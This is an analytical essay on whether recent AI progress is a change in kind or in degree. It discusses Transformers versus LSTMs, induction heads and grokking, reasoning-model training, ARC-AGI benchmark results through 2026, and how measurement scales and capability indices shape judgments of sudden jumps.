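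Much of the missing progress seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text in order and carries forward a memory of fixed size. A Transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in most language models since, can directly access any earlier part of the text it has been given, which is a clear change in how the network works. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a Transformer with older components improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

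Extending these results to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. Dividing the budget better between model size and the amount of text adds a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale add a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360 times. The earlier estimate is still 6.5 times larger.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is about a million times the compute at which the fitted curves begin. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The measured increase from 7.9 to 29 is stronger evidence than the figure of 352.

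A gain that grows with scale does not by itself establish a new principle. When developers divide their budget better, the benefit grows at large scales, even though the network and training procedure stay the same. "Mixture of experts" designs do change how a network works, because each piece of text passes through only some of the network's parts, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate from earlier research that the gain is about a factor of two at any scale.

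The choice of comparison matters here as much as it did for Alcock and Brown's aeroplane. Suppose developers train a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress favoured large scale, but suggests that this may be partly because developers were increasing compute and looked for methods that took advantage of it. If compute had stayed scarce, they might have found methods that helped small models more. If so, the pattern partly reflects what developers were trying to do, and is a less reliable guide to what they could find under other conditions.

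Either way, a small trial may be a poor test of a new method. In the table above, the method with the better exponent looks four times worse at one-thousandth of the scale at which the two methods perform equally. A laboratory that tested it only on small models would probably abandon it.

### A test for basic progress

*We Need Better Standards for AI Research*, a president's message by John McCarthy (1984) in *AI Magazine*, suggests a way to tell a new method from a better score. McCarthy complained of a "Look, ma, no hands" syndrome, in which a researcher would report that a computer had done something no program had done before, without explaining what others could learn from it. He thought it a better result to identify a new "intellectual mechanism" and show that it is necessary or sufficient for some class of problems.

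McCarthy's example was alpha-beta search in chess programs. Suppose a program has found a decent move and is considering another. If it finds one reply that makes the second move worse than the first, it can stop looking at the other replies. People do this naturally, but the first chess programmers had not identified it. Without it, a program sometimes has to examine the square of the number of positions it would otherwise need, so 100 positions become 10,000, and 10,000 become 100 million.

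The benefit therefore grows with the size of the search, much as it does with a better exponent. Alpha-beta search also picks a move exactly as good as the one the full search would pick. An observer could not tell from the moves which method the program was using, but might be able to tell from how long it took.

McCarthy also wanted researchers to state which problems their program could solve, so that students could look for simple ones on which it failed. He thought a suitably tightened Turing test could convince sceptics that human-level AI had arrived. But it was not a scientific criterion for judging research, because it does not identify a mechanism.

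Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* makes a similar point about benchmarks. A higher score may be engineering progress if somebody needs that problem solved, but it is scientific progress only if researchers understand where the improvement came from. Finding this out takes a lot of work because they have to vary both the program and the task.

In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus uses a very different standard, under which a revolution is a radical improvement in an existing capability, or a new capability, that people use widely and benefit from. This standard excludes stunts and laboratory demonstrations, and it doesn't require a new mechanism. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, counts as a revolution because it led to applications in daily use, even though research on neural networks goes back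 to the 1950s. Forbus attributes their later success to decades of work on algorithms and to much more data and computing power.

By McCarthy's standard, much of the credit belongs to the people who worked out how to train such networks long before the products existed. Parkinson and Seely had much the same disagreement about the Vimy. A historian of ideas will probably prefer McCarthy's standard, while an official planning for changes in employment will find Forbus's more useful.

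### Changes of method inside a network

Engineers write alpha-beta search into a program, but a neural network develops its own method during training. Researchers have observed a few networks changing from one method to another.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, small mechanisms in Transformers that continue a repeated pattern. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text and "Mrs" comes up again later, an induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely next word. This usually takes two steps in successive layers. First, one part of the network records, at each word, which word came before it. Then another part finds an earlier word whose recorded predecessor matches the current word, and copies that earlier word.

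In the models the researchers studied, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in that period the models abruptly became better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers altered the network's design to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier. In small models, disabling the heads also removed much of the ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened together.

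A 2025 study by Yin and Steinhardt complicates this account. They disabled different parts of twelve language models and tested how well the models could learn a task from examples in the prompt. This ability depended mainly on function-vector heads, which represent the task the examples illustrate, rather than on induction heads. Many of the function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so the simple copying method may be a step toward a more general one.

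"Grokking" is a more extreme case. Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that a small network could learn its training examples perfectly, still fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly start getting them right. In one experiment on a form of division, the network learned the training examples in under a thousand steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the rest.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening in a similar network. They trained it to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 makes 2, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised those sums, which didn't help it with the others. Later it learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by combining rotations, a method that works for every sum.

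The researchers could then measure each method separately. To see how far the network relied on rotation, they removed the signals that this method used and checked how much worse the network did on its training examples. This reliance grew gradually, long before the network did well on new sums, and for thousands of rounds of training the network used both methods. The sudden improvement on new sums came near the end, as the network lost what it had memorised and the rotation method took over.

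So the score changed suddenly, although the mechanism changed gradually. Even so, memorising and rotating are different principles, because memorising more of the training sums would never have given the network the answer to a new one. The changeover resembles the shift from liners to aeroplanes, when people used both for many years.

This offers limited hope of predicting sudden abilities by watching the inside of a model. Nanda and colleagues could define their measure only after they had examined a finished network and worked out its method. Someone watching the first such network during training would not have known what to measure.

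In 2025, Li and colleagues looked for signs of the same process that can be detected without knowing the method in advance. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters that sends different inputs through different parts of its network, and compared these routes in copies of the model saved at different points in training. Even after the model's loss on some examples had stopped falling, the routes for related examples became more alike, as though the model had started to handle them by a shared method. This happened at different times for different groups of examples, so in a large model, many small changes of method could average out to a smooth curve.

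### Whether reasoning models work on a new principle

Reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024, are a harder case. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained one. Developers begin with an ordinary language model and give it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematical exercises or programming tasks. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its working, and a program marks the final answers.

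Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25. Training raises the probability of everything written in the four attempts that beat the average and lowers it for the other twelve. Nobody has to mark the individual steps. In DeepSeek's experiment, the model's written reasoning grew longer as training went on, and it more often went back to check and revise what it had written.

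If all 16 attempts fail, they all score the same as the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. This is one reason to think the method only brings out abilities the ordinary model had.

Yue and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by giving ordinary models and their reasoning versions many attempts at the same problems. The reasoning versions did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, often hundreds at most, the ordinary models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the reasoning training mainly taught the models to find solutions in fewer attempts that they could already find by luck.

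The same year, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia got a different result by training a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. On some tasks, it succeeded where the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. The two results are compatible. Once training makes a rare success common, the model can build on it to find solutions it couldn't reach before, but that may take longer training than Yue and colleagues examined.

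Another argument for a new principle is that writing out its working lets a model do longer calculations. A Transformer with 60 layers processes each new symbol in 60 successive stages. If it first writes 1,000 symbols of working and reads them back, its final answer can depend on up to 60,000 stages. Some problems need a long chain of steps, each using the result of the last, and a network with a fixed number of layers cannot do all the steps in a single pass. But ordinary models could already write out their working when a user asked them to, and by 2022 researchers had shown that this improved their answers. Reasoning models do it far better and without being asked.

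Reasoning models are closest to what Henderson and Clark call an architectural innovation. The Transformer, learning from rewards and written reasoning steps all existed already, and developers connected them in a new way. The network works on the same principle as earlier language models, but its training has a new source of information. An ordinary model learns mostly by imitating text, while a reasoning model also learns from whether its own solutions were correct. More text of the same kind would not have supplied that information.

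The old method might still have produced the same results with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that switching to reasoning models improved results about as much as using ten times the compute in the initial training on text, although the models cost more to run. If ten times the compute would have been enough, the difference in ability is one of degree, even though the training method is new. But the gain may not stay at ten times. If it grows with scale, as the gain from Transformers seems to, a developer who stuck to the old method would need an ever larger multiple of the compute to keep up.

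McCarthy would also have asked which class of problems the method is enough to solve. The clearest answer so far is problems whose solutions a computer can check. A developer who says that the same training will produce good legal advice has to explain what will check the advice.

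## A wider range of tasks

People who say that AI has changed in kind often mean that it has gained in generality, the range of tasks it can do or learn. Reasoning models have become more general if their training also helps them give legal advice or learn an unfamiliar game. The claim that AI has become more general has at least three versions, and a system can satisfy one without the others.

### More tasks, faster learning and universality

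The simplest version of this test is to count the tasks a system can do, but the count depends on how someone divides up the work. A program that translates between any two of 100 languages does either one task or 9,900, since it can translate each language into 99 others. Makers can also lengthen the list by combining separate tools. A penknife with a corkscrew can do something that a plain one can't, but the corkscrew doesn't help with unfamiliar jobs.

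Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* describes this limitation using Aaron Sloman's distinction between scaling up and scaling out. A vision system scales up if it can label ever larger collections of photographs, but it scales out only if engineers can combine it with new mechanisms to do other jobs, such as describing a scene or helping a robot.

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a stricter version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet thought that skill alone was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. To compare two systems, a tester would:

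1. choose a range of tasks and the level of skill to reach on each;
2. estimate how much each system already knew about the tasks;
3. measure how much practice it needed to reach that level;
4. judge how far the situations in the final test differed from those in practice.

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full version averages this over the range of tasks. Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would solve certain problems. Nobody can calculate such lengths in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring a system.

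DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how skill differs from intelligence on this definition. It learned chess from the rules alone and became stronger than any person, but only after playing itself tens of millions of times. Someone who plays decently after a few hundred games is much less skilled but needed far less practice, although people also bring a lifetime of other knowledge to the game.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes a more dramatic change, the "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system becomes able to do every task of some class, often after a small change. One example is numerals. A Roman clerk with no symbol above M, for 1,000, needed a thousand Ms to write a million. Archimedes invented names for numbers large enough to count the grains of sand that would fill the universe, but his system still had a largest number. Positional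 numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its position, let people write any whole number with ten symbols, and a million takes seven digits. Adding more symbols of the Roman type would only have raised the limit, so positional numerals pass the practical test for a radical difference in kind.

Computers made a similar jump. Charles Babbage designed the Difference Engine in the 1820s to calculate certain kinds of mathematical table. His later Analytical Engine, which nobody built, would have followed instructions on punched cards and chosen its next step based on its results so far. With enough time and storage, it could have carried out any calculation a modern computer can.

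This kind of universality is limited because somebody still has to write the instructions. A laptop from 1995 is also universal in this sense, but nobody thinks it can learn a new job. Deutsch's jump concerns what a machine can do when given the right program, while Chollet's definition concerns how easily a system can find that program itself.

### Tasks and abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI, distinguishes measuring performance on tasks from measuring abilities. A bank that wants a program to read cheques can test it on cheques. An ability, such as spatial reasoning, applies to many tasks, including ones nobody has tried yet. To measure an ability, testers usually arrange problems by difficulty and see how far up the scale a system can go. This works well for weightlifters, because someone who can lift 90 kilograms can be relied on to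 lift 70, but less well for a system that solves very hard problems and fails easy ones.

Researchers may also try to measure an ability but measure a task instead. The Winograd Schema Challenge used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either fear or advocate violence, and the reader must decide who "they" are. Its designers wanted problems that a program could solve only with common sense, not with statistics about which words occur together. According to Cohn, no entrant in the 2016 competition did well enough to reach the second round. A few years later, language models scored about 90 per cent on a standard set of these sentences, and some researchers concluded that the field needed a more probing test.

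One precaution is to hide the tasks. In the General Video Game Playing Competition, programs had to play ten new games that only the organisers knew. Chollet's test, published in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1, applies the same idea to puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) say in *ARC Prize 2024* that it measures generalisation on new tasks rather than skill that someone can prepare in advance.

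### An ARC puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The first grid in each pair is a question and the second is its answer. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle from the public training set, the questions are black grids with green outlines. In the answers, the black squares inside a closed outline have turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. The examples show that an outline counts as closed even when its squares touch only at the corners. A person usually sees the rule within seconds. The next puzzle might be about counting shapes or completing a symmetrical pattern, so remembering the rule about outlines won't help.

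An answer gets credit only if every square is right, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. But giving credit for each square would be worse. In the smallest example from the outline puzzle, 34 of the 36 squares are the same in the question and the answer, so a program that copied the question would score 94 per cent without solving any of the puzzle.

### The claim about o3

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored zero on these puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, the company's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, called this "a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

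The foundation's explanation was that earlier language models stored millions of small programs and fetched whichever one fitted the prompt, but could not combine them into a new program for an unfamiliar problem. It thought o3 could combine them by searching through possible chains of reasoning, though it acknowledged that it was speculating about the details. It added that no amount of extra compute would have got these results from GPT-4. The foundation was therefore claiming a radical difference in kind, which is much more than the score alone can support.

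The size of the leap also depends on what o3 is compared with. Compared with GPT-4o, it gained about 70 points at once. But the best score among specialised programs had already risen from 33 to 55.5 per cent during 2024, according to Chollet and colleagues, on a different hidden set of puzzles. ARC Prize reports that a large combination of competition entries that each used little computing power could reach 81 per cent. So o3 was a leap for general language models, but it continued a rapid rise if programs of any kind are counted.

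The high cost of running o3 weakens the claim that it was practical to use, but not the claim that it could solve the puzzles. It cost about $26 a puzzle with six attempts at each, and about $4,560 with 1,024 attempts, while a person would do the same work for about $5. The extra attempts roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached a similar score for about $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

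Targeted training is a more serious problem for the claim. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. This was within the rules, and the test puzzles had different solutions. But under Chollet's definition, such training belongs in the denominator, as prior knowledge or practice. ARC Prize had not tested a version without it, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the gain came from familiarity with the format. Customers could not find out later either, because OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025.

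### Newer puzzles and games without rules

If o3 had acquired a general ability to handle novelty, that ability should carry over to other tests of novelty. In March, ARC Prize (2025) released ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format. It had expected o3 to score below 30 per cent on them and a smart person without training to score above 95 per cent.

The winner of that year's competition, which limits entrants to modest hardware, scored 24 per cent after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the third-placed entry, which scored 12.64 per cent, as a system that kept adjusting its own parameters during the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent in December 2026 and the best reached 91.25.

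*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the 2026 entries, a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model write and test small programs for each puzzle, and another component revises their answers. Frieder also compressed the model to fit the permitted hardware and trained it further on records of earlier attempts. He concludes that no single component explains the result. A system can therefore become much more capable even if no one can identify one new working principle.

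ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal, and has to experiment to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares how many actions a system uses on each level with how many people use when they first play the game. ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 per cent for people and 0.26 per cent for leading AI models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score at launch as 0.51 per cent.

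In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, 90.4 on the second and 30.2 on the third, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Most people find all three manageable. The scores suggest that models first learned to deal with new puzzles of a familiar type and had more trouble when the type changed. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that models gained a single ability to handle novelty in late 2024.

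The trouble did not last long:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | Below 1% | Not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Not given |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | Not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
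| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not given |

In the standard set-up for the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second set-up also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the effect of the second set-up on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, but did badly at these games, partly because it kept losing its reasoning between moves.

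The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if a developer offers them to all customers and did not design them for the test. He does not accept software made specially for the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues wrote software that has a model turn its theory of each game into a program, check the program against what has happened and plan with it. Using this software, existing models scored 99 per cent on the public games. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran the weaker games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Even so, changing how people used the models produced a very large gain without any change to the models themselves.

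A chart that switched from one set-up to the other between July and September would show a rise from 30 to nearly 100 per cent. On the standard set-up alone, the best score rose from below 1 per cent to 81 per cent in about nine months, with several intermediate scores. That is very fast, but it looks more like a steep slope than a single jump.

Individual games show clearer breaks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. With the developer's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people. Working out a game's rules may be nearly all-or-nothing, while the share of games a model can work out rises gradually.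 This fits Sloman's picture of many small breaks better than the idea of one great divide.

ARC Prize called Astra's results another step change but did not call the model artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. Because this definition covers every human skill, no finite set of games can show that a system meets it, especially games with fixed rules and definite endings. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

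### Learning from repeated attempts

A model can do well on an unfamiliar game by understanding it quickly, without being able to improve over a longer period. Testing for improvement requires comparing the model's later attempts with its earlier ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, describes one such test, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play the complicated board game *Earthborne Rangers* and have the chance to learn from their mistakes. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little evidence that the models learned from them.

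This is closer to Chollet's definition than a single high score would be, since a model that starts well and never improves has skill but isn't acquiring more. However, it is only one game, and the result predates GPT-6 Astra. A model might also fail to improve because the software around it does a poor job of preserving what it has worked out, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's system, which keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses, scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Running the board game with and without such files would help show whether a model is limited by its learning or its memory.

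### A famous proof and some easy mistakes

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he told readers of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

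Three days earlier, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

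On 24 November, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

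The second and third findings are less damaging than they first appear. "No model met the standard on any task" is again a result of all-or-nothing marking. On Epoch's finer scale, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The drop on Google's exam is partly due to requiring several right answers in a row. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get five tries in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so error rates on it are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

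The two findings are still good evidence against universality. In 2024, ARC Prize suggested that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Google's researchers could still make up such tasks, although the best models now fail only a few of them on a single try.

The proof is evidence of how far models can go in a single field with an expert's help. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC competition attribute both the proof and the progress on ARC-AGI-3 to the same abilities: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They may be right, but GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open problem in mathematics while it was still doing badly at the games. Two systems that share an ability may need quite different support to use it.

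The findings show why a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. A person who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly read a simple diagram, so an employer can infer the second ability from the first, but has to test a current model for both.

### First achievements

No machine had done anything like proving the Riemann hypothesis before, but that doesn't show that the machine that did it has a new kind of ability. Anything that keeps improving will pass every level for the first time at some point. In 1985, Sergey Bubka became the first pole-vaulter to clear six metres, using the same basic method as other vaulters. Dick Fosbury won the high jump at the 1968 Olympics with a new method, going over the bar backwards, but did not break the world record.

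There are signs that the Riemann proof continued a rising trend in what AI models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published eleven days before the proof, reports that the new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check, in 30 hours. Checking a known proof is different from finding a new one, and nobody has a reliable scale for ranking these problems. Still, someone who had followed these results would have been less surprised by the Riemann proof than someone who had last looked in 2024.

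A fairer test would be to give older models the same problem, budget and help from a mathematician. The Lean proof would make this unusually practical, because it consists of many smaller statements, each of which a computer can check separately. Researchers could ask a series of Claude models to prove each statement. If the share they can prove rises steadily from one model to the next, the final success probably came from a difference of degree. If older models can prove nearly all the statements but never think of the plan that connects them, the new ability is more likely to lie in planning. Giving the older models the plan would show whether they lacked anything else.

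Which problems models solve next would also help distinguish a change in kind from one in degree. If models are only improving in degree, they should mostly solve problems a little harder than the ones they solved before, with near misses along the way. A new kind of ability should let them solve a cluster of problems in several fields where earlier models had made no progress at all, without separate preparation for each field.

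Researchers also need to know how often the models failed. Suppose a company tries 200 famous problems, and its model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each. The chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent, and the press will report only the success. A historic first may therefore come from a model that rarely solves such problems or from one that solves most of them, and researchers need the full list of attempts to tell which.

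## What the units of measurement can show

Testing a series of models on the same problems produces a list of scores. Judging whether the scores rose steadily or jumped suddenly requires comparing the gaps between them, and many scales do not support that comparison.

### Order, intervals and ratios

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales of measurement by what their numbers mean. Three of his types matter here:

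- Ordinal scales only rank. The runner who finishes second was slower than the winner, perhaps by a yard and perhaps by a mile.
- Interval scales have equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Going from 20°C to 30°C is the same rise as going from 30°C to 40°C, but 40°C is not twice as hot as 20°C.
- Ratio scales also have a true zero. An aeroplane with a range of 1,600 miles can fly twice as far as one with a range of 800.

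Types of measurement scale differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information. A ratio scale allows multiplying every score by the same positive number, as in converting miles to kilometres. An interval scale also allows adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order.

The size of a jump and acceleration are both meaningless on an ordinal scale, which only ranks things. Suppose four successive models score 1, 2, 3 and 10 on such a scale. The last step looks like a jump, but scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give the same ranking with equal steps, and 1, 4, 6 and 7 would give it with shrinking steps. Jump size and acceleration are meaningful on an interval scale because they compare one difference with another. On that scale, the last step would be seven times the step before it, since (10 − 3)/(3 − 2) = 7. Converting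 every score *x* to *ax* + *b* would not change this ratio, because it multiplies both differences by *a*.

Percentage growth is meaningful only on a ratio scale, where zero means none of the quantity. AI Impacts could therefore fit exponential trends to the capacity of ships, but a percentage trend in Celsius temperatures would depend on the scale's arbitrary zero.

Calendar time is useful when the scale of measurement is poor. Sempere counted 41 years before anyone built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern*, which requires only ranking ships by length. Similarly, someone can say that rivals took eight months to match a new model without knowing how much better the model was.

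### Accuracy, odds and mistakes

A test score looks like a ratio scale, since zero means no right answers and 80 right answers are twice as many as 40. It is one, as a count of answers. As a measure of ability, it may do no more than rank. Suppose three successive models get 50, 90 and 99 per cent of the questions right:

| Right answers | Mistakes per 100 | Odds of being right | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
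| 50% | 50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

In percentage points, progress slows sharply, from a gain of 40 to a gain of 9. In the natural logarithm of the odds, shown in the last column, the two gains are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.4. Measured by how many times rarer mistakes have become, progress speeds up, because the first step made them five times rarer and the second ten times.

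Each column is useful for some purpose. An employer who pays a fixed sum to correct each mistake saves more from the first step. An employer who wants to leave the model alone until it makes a mistake gains more from the second, because the average number of answers up to and including the first mistake rises from 2 to 10 in the first step and from 10 to 100 in the second.

One advantage of measuring ability in log-odds is that the gap between two models may be the same on easy and hard questions. Suppose a model gets 50 per cent of the easy questions right and 1 per cent of the hard ones, and its successor gets 90 per cent of the easy ones. The successor's odds of a right answer on the easy questions are nine times as high. If the same ratio holds for the hard questions, it should get about 8 per cent of them. In percentage points, the gap would be 40 on the easy questions and 7 on the hard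 ones. If the successor instead gets 30 per cent of the hard questions, no single number describes its lead on either scale.

### How a capability index works

The usual way to combine many tests into one score comes from educational testing. In the two-parameter logistic model, the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ the question's difficulty and *a*ⱼ its discrimination. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Discrimination sets how quickly the chance changes as ability moves away from that point. For a model whose ability is 2.2 above the difficulty, the chance is 75 per cent if discrimination is 0.5, 90 per cent if it is 1 and 99 per cent if it is 2.

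A computer estimates all of these numbers from the record of who got what right, adjusting every ability, difficulty and discrimination together until the predicted chances match the record as closely as possible. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change them either. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, and the index is an interval scale at best.

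Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in this way in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is therefore 20 points ahead, but this does not mean it is 15 per cent better.

Even the equal steps depend on a convention. An index builder could publish e^θ instead of θ and predict the same results, but a model that gained one point of θ a year would follow a straight line when plotted in θ and a steepening curve when plotted in e^θ. Sudden changes are less sensitive to this choice. Smoothly rescaling an index multiplies the slopes just before and just after a sharp bend by the same factor, so a sudden doubling of the rate is still a doubling, but a gradual acceleration can disappear.

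### Joining old tests to new ones

Any long record of AI progress has to join several benchmarks. If older models took only an old test, newer models took only a new one, and the tests share no questions, the record is compatible with a leap of any size between the two generations. Adding 5 points, or 500, to the ability of every newer model and to the difficulty of every question on the new test would not change any predicted score.

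A single model that takes both tests gives one point where the two scales match, but leaves the relative size of their units unknown. Similarly, knowing only that 0°C is 32°F doesn't tell you how many Fahrenheit degrees make up one Celsius degree. A second shared model of different ability determines the relative size of the units, and additional shared models give some protection against a fluke. Questions that appear in both tests can serve the same purpose.

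Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. According to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and has few results in common with Epoch's public data. The summary concludes that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, even though both have values in the 150s.

### What one number leaves out

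The formula gives each model a single ability score. A model that has improved a great deal at mathematics can end up with the same score as one that has improved moderately at both mathematics and programming. How much each improvement counts depends on which tests the builder included.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index but are 17 points apart on tasks from Epoch's own staff. That difference may matter a lot to an employer.

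An index is particularly weak at registering a new ability. The score does not change unless a test question requires that ability. Even then, if every earlier model failed the question, their results show that it was very hard but not how hard. When a new model succeeds, the calculation can fit that result by lowering the question's estimated difficulty and barely changing the model's estimated ability. The model's score will mostly reflect the questions that other models could answer too.

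Price statisticians have a similar difficulty, called the new-goods problem. A price index compares the cost of the same goods on two dates, but a new product has no earlier price. A common remedy is to wait until the old and new products are on sale together, treat the difference in price as a difference in quality, and follow the new product from then on. Suppose a new lamp costs twice as much to use for an evening as candles and gives ten times the light. This method records no change in price when buyers switch, even though the cost of a given amount of light has fallen by four-fifths.

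In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem by pricing the light itself. A lumen is a unit of light output, and 1,000 lumen-hours cost about 40 cents in 1800 and about a tenth of a cent in 1992, in the prices of the time. Conventional methods would have shown lighting becoming three to five times more expensive over the same period, so the two estimates differ by a factor of roughly a thousand.

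Nordhaus could do this because candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs all supply light, which physicists can measure. AI has no equivalent unit, since proving theorems and answering customers' complaints have no common output. Even the lumen-hour misses a good deal, including the smoke and fires that electric light avoids. For a product with no predecessor, economists sometimes estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have bought it and treat that as its price before it existed. An official could similarly estimate what firms would have paid in 2023 for a system that finishes a week's programming unaided. The estimate would be partly guesswork, but it would at least put a value on the new ability.

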